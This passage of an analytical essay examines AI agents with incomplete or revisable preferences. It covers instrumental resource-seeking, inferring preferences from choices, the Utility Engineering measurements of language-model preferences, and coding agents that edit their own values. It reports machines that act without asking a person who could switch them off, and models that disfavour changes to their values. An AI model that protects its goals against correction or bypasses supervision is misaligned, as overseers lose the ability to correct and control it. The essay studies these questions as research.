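The reflection condition limits how likely such a reversal is. The robot prefers B only if its weight falls below 2. If its weight will always stay between 1 and 5 and must average 3, the chance of a reversal is less than two thirds, because even a two-thirds chance of a weight of exactly 2 would require a weight of 5 in all other cases to keep the average at 3. For a robot that starts with a weight of 4.8, the chance is less than 7%. An agent that is open to revising its values can therefore still be fairly predictable when those values are far from the point at which its choice would change.

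These limits don't apply to predictable changes like those of growing up, which the reflection condition excludes. An observer who had watched similar agents develop might forecast those changes even if the agent didn't expect them.

### Whether the agent would gather resources

Some forecasts about advanced AI don't depend on knowing its goal. Omohundro argued that most advanced systems would protect their goals. He also argued that they would try to acquire resources, because having more resources makes almost any goal easier to achieve.

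This argument can also be made by counting goals. Suppose one route leads to a single outcome, and another keeps ten other outcomes within reach. If the utilities of all eleven outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, the best outcome will be on the second route ten times out of eleven. An observer who knew nothing else about the agent's goal should expect the agent to take that route.

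Both versions assume that the agent cares about outcomes that resources can affect. For example, the twitching robot has no use for a spare battery unless it is also trying to keep twitching as long as possible.

Gaps weaken the argument because every function in the agent's set of utilities has to rank the second route higher. If the functions are drawn independently at random, the chance of this is 83% with two functions but only 15% with twenty. In nearly all the other cases, the two routes are unranked, and the agent uses its choice rule to pick between them. A real agent's functions would probably agree more often than random ones, as the survey robot's do. If a spare battery gave the robot one more unit of knowledge on any route and had no drawbacks, the robot would prefer to take it at every weight from 1 to 5. The argument is therefore stronger for resources that serve all of an agent's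 values than for those that serve some at the expense of others.

Resources that only keep options open are less useful to an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose the robot is on a route to A+, and a larger battery would let it switch to B later. If the robot would then toss a coin between A+ and B, having the battery is worth 5.5 at a weight of 1 and 7.5 at a weight of 5. Without the battery, the robot gets A+, which is worth 5 at a weight of 1 and 9 at a weight of 5. The battery is better at one weight and worse at the other, so the robot has no preference for it, even if it is free.

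The effect of revision depends on how the agent values its future. A value learner that will soon learn which weight is right has an extra reason to want resources that keep both A+ and B available, because it doesn't yet know which it will prefer.

An agent that judges the future by its present values may want fewer resources. Suppose the robot has a weight of 5 today, and a lesson tonight will lower it to 1. A spare battery would let it reach a second reef tomorrow, where it would damage the coral for three units of knowledge. By its present values, that outcome is worth 3, while leaving the reef alone is worth 5, so it would rather not have the battery unless it could use the power to avoid the lesson. Predicting whether the robot will gather resources therefore requires knowing whether it can protect its goal.

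### Telling a gap from a mistake

An observer usually has to work out an agent's preferences from its choices, which is harder when those preferences have gaps. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a machine that learns what a person wants by watching the person choose. They show that a fully rational person who has to choose between incomparable options will seem to make random mistakes.

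In their model, the person has two utility functions and combines them to make each forced choice. The proportions vary from one choice to the next around a usual mix. The chance of choosing x over y is then approximately

P(x over y) ≈ Φ(m / (τ × d))

Here m is x's lead over y in utility under the usual mix, d is the difference between x's leads under the two functions, and τ measures how much the mix varies. Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the result is 0 and about 84% when it is 1. A common model of random mistakes has the same form, but its denominator is the same for every pair of options, while the denominator here grows with the size of d.

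The same model works when a person is watching the robot. Suppose the robot's two functions have weights of 1 and 5, its usual mix is half and half, and τ is ¼. A+ scores 1 less than B under the first function and 3 more under the second. Its average lead over B is 1 and d is 4, so the robot chooses A+ over B about 84% of the time. A+ also leads A by 1 on average. Because that lead is the same under both functions, the robot always chooses A+ over A.

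This gives an observer a way to distinguish a gap from a tie or a tendency to make mistakes:

| Choice | Weight of 3, no mistakes | Weight of 3, random mistakes | Gap, forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50%, by tossing a coin | 50% | 50% |
| A+ over B | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 84% | 100% |

Offering A and B repeatedly won't tell the three robots apart, because they all choose each option about half the time. Offering A+ against B, as in the small-improvement test, shows whether the robot has an exact tie. If it doesn't, offering A+ against A shows whether it makes random mistakes or has a gap. Over 100 choices, the robot that makes random mistakes would pick A over A+ about 16 times, while the robot with a gap would never do so.

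Real mistakes may not follow this pattern. People might find it easier to compare options that differ in only one respect. They would then rarely confuse A+ with A, even if they often made mistakes about A+ and B. Benavoli and colleagues also consider people who can't tell options apart when the options' values are too close. If the robot couldn't detect differences smaller than two units, it would waver between A+ and A as well as between A+ and B.

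The test also assumes that the robot varies its choices when it has a gap. If it follows Bewley's inertia assumption, it will keep whatever it already has, and could look decided. The observer would have to vary the starting point and see whether the robot stays with B when it has B and with A+ when it has A+. Revision can also look like a gap, since a robot whose weight has changed may choose A+ one month and B the next. Its choices would probably come in long runs, whereas a robot with permanent gaps that tosses coins would keep switching.

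A machine that mistakes a gap in a person's preferences for an error can become less likely to accept supervision. In Benavoli and colleagues' main model, a machine has a proposal that it can carry out, drop, or refer to a person who can switch it off. Suppose the machine is certain that A+ is worth 7 to the person and B is worth 6, but expects the person to choose B by mistake 16% of the time. Asking is then worth 0.84 × 7 + 0.16 × 6 = 6.84, so the machine does better to carry out A+ without asking. But choosing B may not be a mistake, because B is better than A+ according to one of the two ways the person values reefs.

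Benavoli and colleagues prove that asking is never the best choice for a machine that is certain of a person's utility function but thinks the person makes mistakes. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a single utility function from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, never asked. To handle gaps in a person's preferences, they let people report that two options are incomparable and have the machine learn several utility functions. If the person is rational, no other action then dominates asking. This doesn't guarantee that the machine will ask, because it may be unable to rank asking against acting, and would then need a choice rule that favoured asking.

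### Forced choices in language models

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons in which people have to pick the better of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues object that this hides cases in which people find the answers incomparable. Their objection also applies to a method researchers have used to measure the models' own preferences.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, combined the answers into probabilities, and found the utilities that best fitted them.

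Larger models chose more decisively and consistently. The chance of finding a cycle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, fell below 1% in the largest models. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete, but they caution that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether preferences are coherent or random.

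The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the larger models' choices weren't random, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that their preferences had no gaps, because the models had no way to report one. A model with many gaps and a consistent choice rule would have looked decisive. If a model always picked the first option when it had no preference, it would have looked exactly indifferent between the two options once the researchers combined the results from both orders.

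The way they fitted the utilities could also hide a gap. They gave each outcome an average utility and its own amount of independent random variation. This model would fit the robot's forced choices between A, A+ and B perfectly if all the variation belonged to B. Adding a fourth option, B+, with seven units of knowledge and a damaged reef, would reveal the problem. To match the robot's choices between the damaged and intact reefs, the model would have to give B+ as much variation as B. It would then predict that the robot chooses B+ over B only about 76% of the time, when the robot always does. Researchers could look for the same pattern in language models by adding small improvements to outcomes on both sides of a difficult comparison.

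The forced-choice method also gives a single exchange rate where there might be a range. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though they note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. If GPT-4o's preferences were incomplete, it might accept some trades, refuse others, and have no preference about the rest, but forced choices would still produce one number.

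A separate test asked whether the fitted utilities could predict answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities were only partly predictive. The questions also described imaginary situations, and a model might act differently on a real task.

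Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models to evaluate futures in which some of their preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rate reversals of strong preferences less favourably, which fits the argument that agents will protect their goals. But the researchers point out that this doesn't show that the models actively resist changes to their values. The study dates from February 2025, so it can't show how complete the preferences of the leading models of late 2026 are.

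### Coding agents that edited their values

A more recent paper, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), tested what happens when AI agents can revise written values while they work. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 worked to improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each, with each session starting from the code the previous one had saved. The agents also read an instruction file, which in most cases included a short statement of values.

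Four of these statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, and each favoured one of openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The openness statement told agents to prefer bold changes to safe ones, and the conservation statement told them to reuse proven approaches. A fifth group of agents read a placebo of similar length about something unrelated, and a sixth read that it had no values. Each group attempted each of six programming tasks ten times.

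In one task from the ALE-Bench benchmark, agents had to write a program that drew a polygon meeting certain constraints. When the values stayed fixed, an observer who knew whether an agent had read the openness or the conservation statement could have predicted the general type of program it would write. All ten openness runs ended with programs that searched more freely over the cells of a grid, while all ten conservation runs ended with programs that adjusted the polygon column by column.

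Liang and colleagues then repeated the task with agents that could edit their values in every session and keep the changes. These were the average final scores:

| Starting values | Fixed | Self-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
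| Gap between highest and lowest | 60,383 | 20,391 |

The averages were spread about three times as widely with fixed values as with self-edited ones. Most of the difference came from the two extremes. With self-edited values, openness scores fell and conservation scores rose, and these were the only statistically significant changes. Openness still had the highest average and conservation the lowest.

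The agents' starting values were less useful for prediction once the agents could revise them. Predicting the overall average for every group would have been much more accurate with self-edited values than with fixed ones. One plausible explanation is that all the agents worked on the same task and could check their programs with the same scoring tool. A preliminary reading found that most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task. The statements also tended to grow to several times their original length. If agents revise their values under a shared pressure, knowing that pressure may be more useful than knowing their starting values. Campolo's agent would have no such score, so its values might not converge in the same way.

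The averages don't show whether individual runs became more predictable, since two groups can have similar averages even if the runs within each vary widely. The averages are also uncertain because each group had only ten runs. Liang and colleagues tested self-editing on just this task and didn't check whether the revised values would affect the agents' other work. The agents edited instructions while the underlying model stayed the same, so a deeper change of values could have different effects.

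The agents' values also mattered more when the agents were allowed to change more. In the sliding-tile game 2048, agents with fixed values could either rewrite the whole program or adjust the settings of an existing one. The gap between the highest and lowest group averages was 1.81 standard deviations when they could rewrite everything, but 0.70 when they could only adjust the settings. An observer who can't find out an agent's values may therefore be able to predict its results better by limiting what it can change.
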